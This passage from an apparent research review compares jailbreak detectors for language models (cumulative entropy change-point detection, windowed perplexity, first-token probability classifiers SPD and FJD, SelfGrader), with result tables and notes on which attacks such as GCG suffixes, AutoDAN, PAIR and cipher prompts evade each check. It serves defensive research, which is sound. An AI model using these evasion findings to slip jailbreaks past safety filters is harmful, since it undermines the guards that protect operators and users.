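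| LLaMA-2-13B | 10 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 10 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CPD has the higher F1 on every model, although its lead on Vicuna-7B is only 0.001. Its leads on Vicuna-13B and Qwen2.5-7B are also small compared with the variation between test sets, across which its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.11. The windowed filters may have been slightly disadvantaged because their windows didn't overlap. In an appendix, CPD scored somewhat higher than SPD, the first-token detector of Candogan and colleagues.

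An F1 of 0.82 still means many false alarms. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that CPD flagged were attacks, which together with the F1 implies that it caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the benign prompts. By the same calculation, the 15-token windowed filter caught 83% of the attacks and flagged 42% of the benign prompts. Neither detector is accurate enough to refuse prompts on its own at these thresholds, which the researchers chose for a high F1 rather than a tolerable number of false alarms.

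Alshaalan and Rodrigues also raised the perplexity of the benign prompts to test the detectors on unusual but harmless text. When the target was three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, CPD's average F1 over the six models rose from 0.81 to 0.82, while the best windowed filter's fell from 0.77 to 0.74. In an earlier and smaller test on LLaMA-2-7B, the 15-token filter flagged 99% of benign prompts under this condition. That figure partly reflects tuning for F1, because a detector that can't beat the baseline F1 of 0.67 scores highest by flagging everything.

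The researchers attribute CPD's stability to the steadier entropy of benign text. Prompt length may also contribute, because Alon and Kamfonas found that short prompts tend to have high perplexity, and a short prompt has few tokens over which the sum can grow. The researchers chose a new threshold for each condition, so the test doesn't show what happens when traffic changes and the threshold stays the same.

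### Separating the effect of accumulation from the effect of entropy

CPD differs from a windowed perplexity filter in two ways. It uses entropy in place of NLL, and it accumulates evidence over the message instead of taking the highest window. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested all four combinations on LLaMA-2-7B, with $k = 0$ for the cumulative sum and a window of one token for the alternative:

| Method | F1 with NLL | F1 with entropy | AUROC with NLL | AUROC with entropy |
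|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 0.874 | 0.818 | 0.918 | 0.878 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.706 |

Using a cumulative sum raises F1 by 0.14 with NLL and by 0.12 with entropy. Replacing NLL with entropy lowers F1 by 0.06 with the cumulative sum and by about 0.04 without it. The best detector in this experiment therefore used NLL, the same quantity a perplexity filter uses, but added it up differently. At least on this model, CPD's lead over windowed perplexity is evidence for using a cumulative sum, not for using entropy.

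NLL may do better because it contains information that entropy lacks. According to *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the two are equal on average when the model samples its own tokens. They aren't necessarily equal when an attacker chooses the tokens. Gibberish raises the model's entropy and is also more surprising than that entropy would suggest, and NLL reflects both effects. If an attacker picks only likely tokens, the extra surprise can vanish or turn negative, and entropy might then be the better signal. The ablation has no separate results for fluent attacks, so it doesn't show which signal works better on them.

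Alshaalan and Rodrigues still use entropy in the rest of their paper, because they think it allows a baseline from the system prompt and NLL doesn't. But the system prompt's tokens have NLLs too, and a builder could also take a baseline from ordinary user messages. Anyone building such a detector should try both signals on their own data, especially since the computation is almost the same.

Accumulation also makes the score depend on the length of the message. Even if $Z$ averages zero, the running sum can drift further in a long prompt than in a short one. The effect is much stronger with a negative slack. At $k = -0.5$, a message whose entropy stays at the baseline gains half a point per token, so it scores 10 after 20 tokens and 50 after 100.

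Setting $k = -0.5$ gave CPD its highest F1 on all six models, between 0.81 and 0.86, while $k = 0.5$ gave the lowest, between 0.70 and 0.85. Alshaalan and Rodrigues treat $k = -0.5$ as a variant outside the classical method. Its success suggests that CPD may partly be detecting length, because every attack consists of a request plus a suffix, and the researchers matched the benign prompts to the attacks on perplexity but not on length. A detector that only counted tokens would be a useful baseline, since Alon and Kamfonas found length informative for GCG.

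### Testing on unseen attack families

In the main test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold on a mixture containing all five suffix families. An operator may face suffixes from a new attack program, so they also left out one family at a time, set the threshold on the other families and the benign prompts, and tested it on the missing family and the benign prompts. They did this with pools of three, four and five families.

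CPD lost its F1 advantage at $k = 0$. Its mean F1 was 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47 for the three pools, compared with 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48 for the best windowed filter. With $k = -0.5$, CPD led by 0.02 to 0.03. The comparison slightly favours windowed perplexity, because the researchers picked the best window for each model and family after seeing the results. Even so, the test gives no reason to expect CPD at its standard setting to catch a new kind of suffix better than windowed perplexity does.

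The fall in F1 from about 0.8 to below 0.5 looks worse than it is. Much of it comes from the proportion of attacks in the test data. Take a detector that always catches 84% of attacks and flags 22% of benign prompts, and test it against 1,012 benign prompts each time:

| Attacks in the test | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,012 | 850 | 223 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
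| 200 | 168 | 223 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 84 | 223 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The detector is equally good in every row, but its F1 halves when there are only 100 attacks. The F1 from flagging every prompt also falls, from 0.67 in the top row to 0.28 with 200 attacks. CPD's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks, stayed close to windowed perplexity's and averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 at $k = -0.5$. Both detectors could therefore still rank unseen attacks above most benign prompts. But imbalance doesn't explain why CPD lost its lead, because both detectors were tested on the same mixture.

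### Locating the suffix and saving calls to Llama Guard

An alarm is more useful if it also indicates which part of the message caused it. A service could then delete or inspect that part and answer the rest. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recorded where each detector fired on LLaMA-2-7B, again with the thresholds that maximised F1. The percentages are shares of all the prompts flagged by that detector, including benign ones:

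| Detector | Only before the suffix | Before and inside | Only inside the suffix | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD | 0% | 0% | 79.6% | 20.5% |
| Windowed, 1 token | 1.6% | 12.9% | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Windowed, 5 tokens | 0.1% | 23.0% | 39.5% | 37.4% |
| Windowed, 10 tokens | 0% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 39.9% |
| Windowed, 15 tokens | 0% | 27.6% | 38.7% | 33.7% |
| Windowed, 20 tokens | 0% | 37.9% | 17.0% | 45.1% |

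Among the attacks, all of CPD's alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 31% to 76% for the windowed filters. Part of this difference comes from the scoring rule. A 20-token window often covers the end of the request and the start of the suffix, and the rule puts it in the "before and inside" column even though its location is roughly right.

CPD also benefits from its high threshold, because the harmful requests are usually a single sentence and the sum rarely reaches the threshold before the suffix starts. A suffix after a long and difficult document would be a harder test. The table shows where the alarm fired, which can be many tokens after the change. It doesn't show how close the estimated onset was to the true start of the suffix, and a service would need that estimate to cut the text in the right place.

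CPD can also be used to select which prompts need a slower check. Llama Guard is a language model from Meta that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and each call took about half a second on the graphics processor in this experiment. The combined system scores every prompt with CPD, treats those scoring below a gate threshold as benign, and sends the rest to Llama Guard. CPD needs only a few arithmetic operations per token once the model has computed its probabilities.

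For this test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used a separate stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724, or 4.2%, were attacks:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0% |
| With CPD as the gate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| With 5-token windowed perplexity as the gate | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0% |
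| With CPD as the gate | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |
| With 10-token windowed perplexity as the gate | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |

With the first version of Llama Guard, the gate avoided 7,301 calls, or a little over an hour of computing at 0.55 seconds each. It also lowered recall from 0.85 to 0.82, or roughly 20 more missed attacks. The gate cannot raise recall, because the system flags a prompt only if both detectors flag it. Some of the GCG suffixes in the stream were designed to fool Llama Guard as well as the protected model, and any that do fool Llama Guard will get through whatever CPD's score is. To catch them, an operator would have to act on CPD's alarm even when Llama Guard didn't flag the prompt, and accept more false alarms.

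The savings depend on how one picks the gate threshold. The table gives the highest saving at which F1, rounded to two decimals, was still at its best. At the exact peak of F1, the savings were 22.3% and 16.7%, which are the figures Alshaalan and Rodrigues give for realistic traffic in their plain-language summary. The share of attacks may be realistic, but the researchers selected benign prompts with about three times the perplexity of fluent attacks instead of sampling ordinary traffic. This puts a perplexity gate at a disadvantage, so windowed perplexity might save more calls on easier traffic.

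### Entropy trends at intermediate layers

CPD takes its entropy from the model's final predictions. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, however, and one can also compute a provisional prediction partway up. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for signs of jailbreaks there. They used the logit lens, which takes the internal vector $\mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)}$ at token position $t$ and layer $\ell$ and converts it to probabilities with the matrix $W_U$ that the model normally applies only at the end:

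$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)})$$

They did this at eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b and got a sequence of entropies along the prompt for each layer. The method needs no extra run of the model, but it needs access to the internal vectors, which even a service that returns full output probabilities may not provide.

They computed simple statistics for each sequence, such as the mean and maximum, and measures of its trend. One trend measure, Kendall's $\tau$, compares every pair of positions. It is the number of pairs in which entropy rises minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. For entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, one pair rises and five fall, so $\tau$ is −4/6, or −0.67. Another measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. In the same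 example, two of the three steps go down, so monotonicity is 0.67 if the typical direction is downward.

Harmful prompts had falling entropy on Llama and Qwen but rising entropy on Gemma. CPD detects only a rise above the system prompt's level, so a falling trend would not trigger it. The two studies also used different attacks. Nikolenko and colleagues took harmful requests without optimised suffixes from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and compared them with benign prompts from UltraChat and WildJailbreak.

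The table gives average AUROCs over the six pairings of a harmful with a benign collection:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, about 69% of the way up | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Kendall's $\tau$, about 69% of the way up | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's $\tau$, final layer | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Mean entropy, about 69% of the way up | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
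| Mean entropy, final layer | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend carries most of the signal and that it is clearest at intermediate depth. This fits the results for $\tau$, although the drop on Qwen is tiny. But the mean entropy at the final layer does nearly as well on Llama and Qwen as the best intermediate score. A defender of those two models might get most of the benefit from the ordinary output probabilities. (The figures for mean entropy may be a little flattering, because they come from tables that seem to count whichever direction separates the prompts better.)

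The high scores depended on the choice of benign prompts. JailbreakBench includes harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. With these as the benign set, average monotonicity AUROC fell to 0.35 on Llama, 0.35 on Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the two kinds of prompt. But complete overlap would give 0.5, and lower values mean that the score ranked harmless prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones more often than not. Against StrongREJECT on Llama, the AUROC was 0.09, so the harmless prompt got the more suspicious score in about nine out of ten pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt.

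One possible explanation is that the score responds to the form of a prompt, such as a short command, and that this form was more common in the harmful collections than in UltraChat. Nikolenko and colleagues agree that the signal reflects a prompt's structure more than its harmfulness. They call their results a diagnosis, not a finished detector. They leave to future work both attacks designed to evade the score and comparisons with perplexity, prompt length and topic.

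They also did not check whether any prompt made a model produce harmful output. The Llama and Gemma versions they used were base models, which lack the chat training that teaches a model to refuse, so a jailbreak had little to overcome. The study therefore shows that entropy can separate some collections of harmful requests from some collections of ordinary ones, but leaves open whether entropy can detect a disguised request or an optimised suffix.

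*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later defence, supports accumulating deviations from a baseline, though it uses attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. It takes the last part of each prompt as that prompt's baseline and adds up deviations from it while the model writes its answer. When the total grows, the system weakens or reverses the changes that one layer makes to the model's internal vectors.

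On Llama-3.1-8B, the system stopped 97% of the attacks in seven test sets and refused 1.4% of harmless but sensitive requests. Removing the baseline raised the refusal rate for those harmless requests to 78%, and removing accumulation raised it to 83%, but the system still stopped about 94% of attacks in both cases. The two components therefore mainly prevented false alarms. Dang and colleagues found that the most informative layers were mostly in the early to middle part of the network, at depths that differed between models. They chose these layers by separating harmful requests from school mathematics problems, a much easier task than separating them from harmless questions on the same subjects.

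## Reading the probabilities of the first answer tokens

A jailbreak has to change the model's answer, and the first few tokens often determine whether the model refuses or complies. A detector can read the model's probabilities at these positions and stop the answer before the user sees any of it.

### Refusal and compliance compete for the first token

Suppose a model's refusals start with "I" and its helpful answers start with "Sure". The table gives invented first-token probabilities for a harmful request on its own and with two jailbreaks.

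| Prompt | "I" | "Sure" | Another token | Entropy | Top-1 probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Jailbreak that barely works | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Jailbreak that works completely | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

Entropy is high only while the model is about equally likely to begin with a refusal or with compliance. If the jailbreak overcomes the refusal completely, the probabilities are as concentrated on one opening as they were before the attack, and neither entropy nor top-1 probability can detect it. A detector based on these measures therefore works only if refusal still has a substantial probability.

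Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, suggest three possible reasons why jailbreaks lower the model's confidence: safety training may keep refusals probable even when the attack succeeds, the attack text may take up most of the model's attention, or the text may be unlike anything in the training data. Only the first explanation clearly predicts a stronger signal in models with better safety training. Candogan and colleagues found some support for that explanation, since their detector needed fewer example attacks on the better-aligned models.

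### How SPD computes its features

Candogan and colleagues call their detector SPD (single-pass detection). It has four steps:

1. Let the model begin its answer, and record the logits at the first five positions.
2. Convert the logits to probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and keep the 50 most probable tokens at each position.
3. Take minus the logarithm of each of these probabilities, which gives 5 × 50 = 250 numbers:

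$$h_{i,j} = -\log p_{i,j}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,5, \quad j = 1,\dots,50$$

4. Give the 250 numbers to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary leaving the widest margin between two groups of examples. If the result is "attacked", withhold the answer.

The support vector machine learns its boundary from prompts labelled as attacked or benign. Its radial basis function kernel allows the boundary to curve. The 250 numbers represent how probable the leading candidates are, but not which tokens they are. SPD therefore can't distinguish a highly probable "I" from an equally probable "Sure" at the first position, although the probabilities at later positions may differ.

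Candogan and colleagues chose these sizes by experiment. With fewer than 20 tokens per position, SPD caught considerably fewer attacks, and reading beyond the fifth position brought little improvement. They count the procedure as one forward pass, but a model that generates one token at a time needs five steps to reach the fifth position. The delay is still short, at 0.23 seconds per prompt on Llama 2 and 0.36 on Vicuna.

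### The shift in logits and the rise in entropy

Candogan and colleagues report that under attack the logits shift downwards and the entropy of the first token rises. The first change does not imply the second, because lowering every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, and therefore also the entropy and SPD's features. A downward shift can help SPD only if some logits fall more than others.

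Their explanation for the shift starts from an attack that tries to make one target token, such as "Sure", more probable. The loss is $-\log p_1$, where token 1 is the target. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_1} = p_1 - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial l_t} = p_t \quad \text{for } t \neq 1$$

Reducing the loss pushes the target's logit up and every other logit down. Since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all logits fall. But the derivatives add up to zero, so adjusting the logits directly would leave their average unchanged. The attack can only change the prompt, however. Candogan and colleagues offer the derivation as an intuition, not a proof.

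The derivation also doesn't predict that entropy stays high. When a refusal is initially the most likely response, raising the probability of "Sure" increases the entropy until "Sure" becomes more likely than the refusal, then lowers it. Attacks that only just succeed would therefore have high entropy, while stronger ones might not.

SPD's features can show a rise in entropy as a fall in most of the numbers. For example:

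| | Four most probable tokens | Minus log probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt | 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04, 3.91, 4.61, 4.61 | 0.21 |
| Attacked prompt | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.92, 1.20, 1.61, 2.30 | 1.28 |

The top token has become less probable, so its negative log probability rises, while those of the other three tokens fall. This may be what Candogan and colleagues mean when they write that attacks shift the negative log probabilities to smaller values.

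They also checked whether SPD merely recognises answers that begin with "Sure, here is", the opening that many automated attacks aim for. They asked the model to start its answers to benign prompts with this phrase, and it did so 96.5% of the time. SPD's false positive rate on Vicuna fell from 11.8% to 0.5%, so the phrase by itself evidently doesn't trigger the detector. Asking for a fixed opening probably made the model more certain, which moved the benign prompts further from the attacks.

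### SPD's results by attack and model

The main tests used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Vicuna with 13 billion. The attacks came from GCG and three programs that write readable text. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, and PAP rewrites it as an attempt at persuasion. Alshaalan and Rodrigues call this AutoDAN program AutoDAN-HGA and use the name AutoDAN for a different one. The benign prompts were everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and short factual questions from QNLI.

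The perplexity filter in the table uses the protected model to compute the perplexity of the whole prompt. Its threshold is the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, as in Jain et al.

| | Llama 2, SPD | Llama 2, perplexity | Vicuna, SPD | Vicuna, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG caught | 99.8% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 75.3% |
| AutoDAN caught | 100% | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |
| PAIR caught | – | – | 79.3% | 100% |
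| PAP caught | – | – | 84.0% | 0% |
| AlpacaEval flagged | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| QNLI flagged | 0% | 3.6% | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| F1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

SPD is nearly perfect on Llama 2. On Vicuna it catches far more attacks than the perplexity filter, but it also flags about one benign prompt in eight. A service could hardly refuse that many. The comparison also doesn't show how many attacks the filter would catch at the same false positive rate.

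The perplexity filter caught none of the AutoDAN attacks partly because of where its threshold was set. Chen and colleagues found that perplexity caught 93% of AutoDAN attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, at a false positive rate of 30%. That rate is too high for most services, but the result shows that AutoDAN prompts tended to have higher perplexity than the benign prompts in that test.

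The filter's 100% on PAIR is harder to explain, because PAIR's prompts are fluent and Candogan and colleagues themselves list it among the attacks that avoid perplexity filters. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.27 against PAIR on Llama 2. The 100% figure needs to be checked before anyone relies on it.

Candogan and colleagues used Llama Guard to remove test attacks that hadn't produced a harmful answer from the target model. The detection rates are therefore shares of successful attacks and would probably be lower if failed attempts were included.

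On Llama 3, SPD detected 98% of 50 GCG attacks and 85% of 20 PAIR attacks, with about 2% false positives, after training on only 34 attacks.

For models that return only the five most probable tokens, Candogan and colleagues read 25 positions instead of five and calculated the probabilities from those five logits alone, so the model must write 25 tokens before the check is complete.

| Model, top five tokens only | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
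|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna | 78.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.2% | 13.3% |

Restricting the probabilities had almost no effect on Llama 2 but lowered the share of attacks caught on Vicuna by 15 percentage points. The averages for the GPT models hide large differences between attacks. SPD caught 98% of AutoDAN attacks on GPT-3.5 but 71% of GCG attacks, and on GPT-4o-mini it caught 96% of GCG attacks but 71% of PAIR attacks. The GPT-4 test had just 40 attacks, and SPD missed six, all of them GCG.

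The F1 scores were 0.88 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini. The low value for GPT-4 seems to come from counting prompts instead of averaging rates. It would be about 0.87 if calculated from rates, like the others.

### How much SPD depends on its training examples

If every jailbreak left the same mark on the first tokens, a classifier that had learned from one attack would recognise the others. Candogan and colleagues tested this on Vicuna by training SPD on different attacks:

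| Attack tested | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR | Trained on GCG and PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 13% | 2% |
| PAIR | 5% | 0% | 83% | 71% |
| PAP | 36% | 3% | 84% | 68% |

The detector trained on GCG caught none of the AutoDAN attacks, and the one trained on AutoDAN caught none of the GCG attacks. Detectors transferred better between related attacks. One trained on PAIR caught 84% of PAP attacks, which also rewrite the whole request. Candogan and colleagues conclude that the training set needs an example of each type of attack but not of each attack program. They add that retraining takes only a few seconds, so the detector is easy to update once a new type is known. Retraining doesn't help with the first attacks of that type.

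The number of examples matters less than their variety. With one example per attack program, SPD caught 97% of the attacks on Llama 2 at a false positive rate of 0.3%. On Vicuna, the same setup caught 76% at a false positive rate of 23%.

SPD can also wrongly flag benign prompts of a kind missing from its training data. The original detector for Vicuna flagged 67.6% of programming tasks from the CodeXGLUE collection. Adding 200 of these tasks to the training set lowered the rate to 8.6%. On Llama 2, the rate was 0.2% even without them. Anyone deploying SPD should train it on samples of every kind of prompt the service receives, especially code.

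Candogan and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a text classifier, on the words of the same prompts. It caught 97% of GCG and 59% of PAIR attacks but no AutoDAN or PAP attacks. They attribute the AutoDAN and PAP failures partly to RoBERTa's short input limit, which cuts off AutoDAN's long prompts, and partly to having only five PAP examples. SPD's advantage over this classifier therefore comes partly from these limitations, not only from reading the output.

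In the other version, the support vector machine received the model's final internal vector instead of the output probabilities. On Vicuna, the false positive rate fell from about 12% to 0.3% or less, and the detection rate rose for every attack except PAP, where it dropped from 84% to 64%. This version may be the better choice for someone who can read the model's internal vectors.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues treat CPD's lead over SPD only as supporting evidence and leave the comparison out of their main results. Their benchmark doesn't include rewritten requests such as PAIR's, which have no suffix for CPD to detect. CPD also uses labelled attacks only to set a threshold, whereas SPD has to learn what each type of attack looks like.

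### Free Jailbreak Detection

Chen and colleagues reduce the first-token signal to a single number, the top-1 probability. They observed that Llama 2 was less confident under jailbreaks than on benign prompts, and built a detector called Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD) that tries to widen this gap:

1. Put a short affirmative instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", in front of the user's message.
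2. Let the model process the combined prompt, and take the logits for the first answer token.
3. Divide the logits by a temperature $\tau$ and compute the top-1 probability:

$$P_{1,\tau} = \max_{v \in V} \frac{e^{l_v/\tau}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{l_u/\tau}}$$

4. Flag the prompt if $P_{1,\tau}$ is below a threshold. Otherwise, let the model finish the answer it has already begun.

The instruction is meant to raise confidence more on benign prompts than on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt influenced Vicuna's first token and found that the instruction had more influence when the rest of the prompt was benign.

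The purpose of the temperature is less obvious, because dividing all logits by the same number never changes which token is the favourite. It can, however, change which of two prompts has the more confident prediction. Chen and colleagues give this example:

| Logits | Top-1 probability, $\tau = 1$ | Top-1 probability, $\tau = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10, 8, 8 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

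A higher temperature reduces confidence more when many other tokens are nearly as probable as the top token. The authors believe that jailbreaks typically produce this pattern. They choose the temperature using labelled training data, so FJD still needs some attack examples.

The table gives the AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. "Confidence" is the temperature-scaled top-1 probability without the instruction. Cipher attacks have the model converse in a code. The first group of handwritten jailbreaks sets the model's helpfulness against its safety training, and the second uses forms of input that safety training didn't cover.

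| Attack | Llama 2: perplexity | Llama 2: confidence | Llama 2: FJD | Vicuna: perplexity | Vicuna: confidence | Vicuna: FJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| AutoDAN | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Cipher | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Handwritten, competing aims | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Handwritten, unusual input | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

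FJD beats perplexity on every readable attack in the table. On GCG, which produces unreadable prompts, FJD is slightly better on Llama 2 but much worse on Vicuna, where it caught 62% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 28%. Perplexity caught 97% with a false positive rate of 4%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge FJD's weakness on unreadable prompts.

An AUROC near zero means the score separates the two groups, but in the opposite direction. Cipher prompts had lower perplexity than benign ones because they follow a fixed, predictable format. A rule that flagged unusually low perplexity would have worked very well on them.

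Similarly, GCG made Vicuna more confident in its first token, and flagging high confidence would have given an AUROC of 0.97. This fits the third row of the invented example, in which a jailbreak has overcome the refusal completely. Vicuna has weaker safety training than Llama 2, and an attack optimised to produce a compliant answer may leave little probability for other first tokens.

The reversal may also explain why SPD transferred badly between GCG and AutoDAN. On the larger Vicuna, the size that Candogan and colleagues used, confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 on GCG and 0.05 on AutoDAN. AutoDAN prompts made the model more certain than benign prompts did, while GCG prompts made no consistent difference. A support vector machine can learn both patterns if it is trained on examples of both, but a single threshold on confidence can only flag prompts on one side of it.

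Most of FJD's improvement comes from the instruction. On AutoDAN attacks against the smaller Vicuna, adding the instruction raised the AUROC from 0.16 to 0.79, while changing the temperature alone raised it only to 0.17. The instruction's wording also affects detection. On Llama 2, four alternative instructions gave AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96 on AutoDAN, compared with 0.89 without an instruction, but three of the four did slightly worse than no instruction on Cipher.

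Chen and colleagues therefore tried learning the instruction, in a version called FJD-LI. It replaces the instruction's words with numerical vectors and adjusts them until the first-token distribution is nearly flat for attacks and puts nearly all its probability on one token for benign prompts. They trained it on GCG and AutoDAN attacks. On Vicuna, the AUROC rose from 0.80 to almost 1.00 on AutoDAN, and from 0.86 to 0.93 on Cipher, which wasn't in the training data. Customers who can send the model only text can't use FJD-LI, because they can't insert the vectors.

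Averaging confidence over several tokens helped with some models and attacks but made detection of AutoDAN much worse. SPD uses five positions without this problem, perhaps because it does not average them.

FJD adds very little computing time. A set of benign prompts took 396 seconds with FJD and 394 without it, compared with 412 for the perplexity filter. But the instruction FJD adds also changes the model's answers. Chen and colleagues describe its effect on benign prompts as small, but in one of their two quality tests the model's win rate rose from 9.4% to 19.6%, and in the other its score fell from 0.5 to 0.4. Builders should recheck answer quality after adding the instruction.

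### Asking the model for a grade

A detector can also ask a model a question about the prompt and read the probabilities of the first answer token. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks for a grade from 0 to 9. The grader can be the protected model itself or a separate one. It receives the user's message inside a prompt that explains the safety rules and includes graded examples. SelfGrader reads the logits of the ten digits at the first answer position and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. The score is the average grade, weighted by these probabilities.

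It does this twice, asking once how malicious the message is and once how benign it is. With $s^{+}$ for the malicious grade and $s^{-}$ for the benign one, the combined score is

$$s = \lambda s^{+} + (1-\lambda)(9 - s^{-})$$

where $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. Suppose the model splits its malicious grade between 8 and 9, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so that $s^{+}$ is 8.3. If its benign grade averages 1.5, the combined score is (8.3 + 7.5) / 2, or 7.9. Reading the probabilities preserves more information than reading the written grade, which would have been 8 whether the model was nearly certain or torn between 8 and 9.

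SelfGrader uses the same kind of numbers as SPD, but it measures how harmful the model rates the content, whereas SPD and FJD detect unusual distributions. A probability of 0.96 on the digit 0 has the same entropy as a probability of 0.96 on the digit 9, but the first is a rating of "harmless" and the second a rating of "dangerous". SelfGrader can therefore flag a plainly worded harmful request that causes no anomaly. It can also miss an attack whose purpose is disguised well enough to get a harmless rating.

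Zhang and colleagues report strong detection with few false positives across several models, and give a theoretical bound on the grading error. With enough well-chosen examples, the score differs from the ideal grade by at most

$$\Gamma = \xi_{\text{lab}} + \xi_{\text{ord}} + 9(\varepsilon + \epsilon_{\text{LM}})$$

The terms of the bound represent errors in the example grades, a mismatch between the digits and the intended scale, uncertainty about the rule the examples are meant to teach, and the model's errors in applying that rule. The last two are multiplied by nine, so if they sum to 0.1, they alone allow an error of 0.9 of a grade. The bound doesn't prove that the grader judges well, because the grader's error is one of its terms. It also applies only to the range of messages the examples are meant to represent, and a new kind of jailbreak may fall outside that range.

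SelfGrader needs two additional runs with long prompts, so using it is more like running a guard model such as Llama Guard than reading probabilities already computed for the answer. Unlike a trained guard model, SelfGrader can follow new safety rules as soon as someone rewrites its prompt and examples.

### Plain harmful requests, borderline requests and reasoning models

If refusal and compliance compete for the first token, SPD and FJD should behave differently on three kinds of input that their tests leave out.

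A harmful request without an attack should look normal to both detectors, because a well-trained model refuses it confidently. Failing to flag the request does no harm as long as the model refuses. But a model with weak safety training may answer just as confidently, and then neither detector finds a conflict. To stop such answers, an operator also needs to check content.

A detector may also flag harmless requests that sound dangerous. Asked "How do I kill a Python process?", a cautious model may split its probability between explaining the command and refusing, and its first-token probabilities could then resemble those of a jailbreak that barely works. Candogan and colleagues used everyday instructions, factual questions, school science and code as benign prompts, and Chen and colleagues used conversations, reasoning problems and language tests. Neither set focuses on harmless requests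 that sound dangerous. Nikolenko and colleagues found that their entropy score, which they computed within the prompt, failed on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. A builder should measure the false positive rate on such requests separately and add some of them to the benign training examples.

Llama 2, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and the other models in the SPD and FJD tests normally begin their answers immediately, but a reasoning model first writes a long passage working out what to do. Its first generated token may be "Okay" for nearly every prompt, in which case the probabilities at that position would be of little use for predicting whether the model will refuse.

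The first token after the reasoning may tell the detector little, because the reasoning has probably already determined whether the model will refuse. If the model has just written that it should decline, a refusal is nearly certain, and if it has concluded that it should help, "Sure" may be equally certain. Any uncertainty would have occurred earlier, at a position in the reasoning that can't be known in advance. Adding up a score over the reasoning tokens, as STAR does for backdoors, therefore seems more suitable than reading five fixed positions.

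A detector could also run the model again with its reasoning switched off and read the first token's probabilities in that answer. The extra run takes more compute, and the model may be easier or harder to jailbreak without reasoning, so the result might not apply to the answer the user receives.

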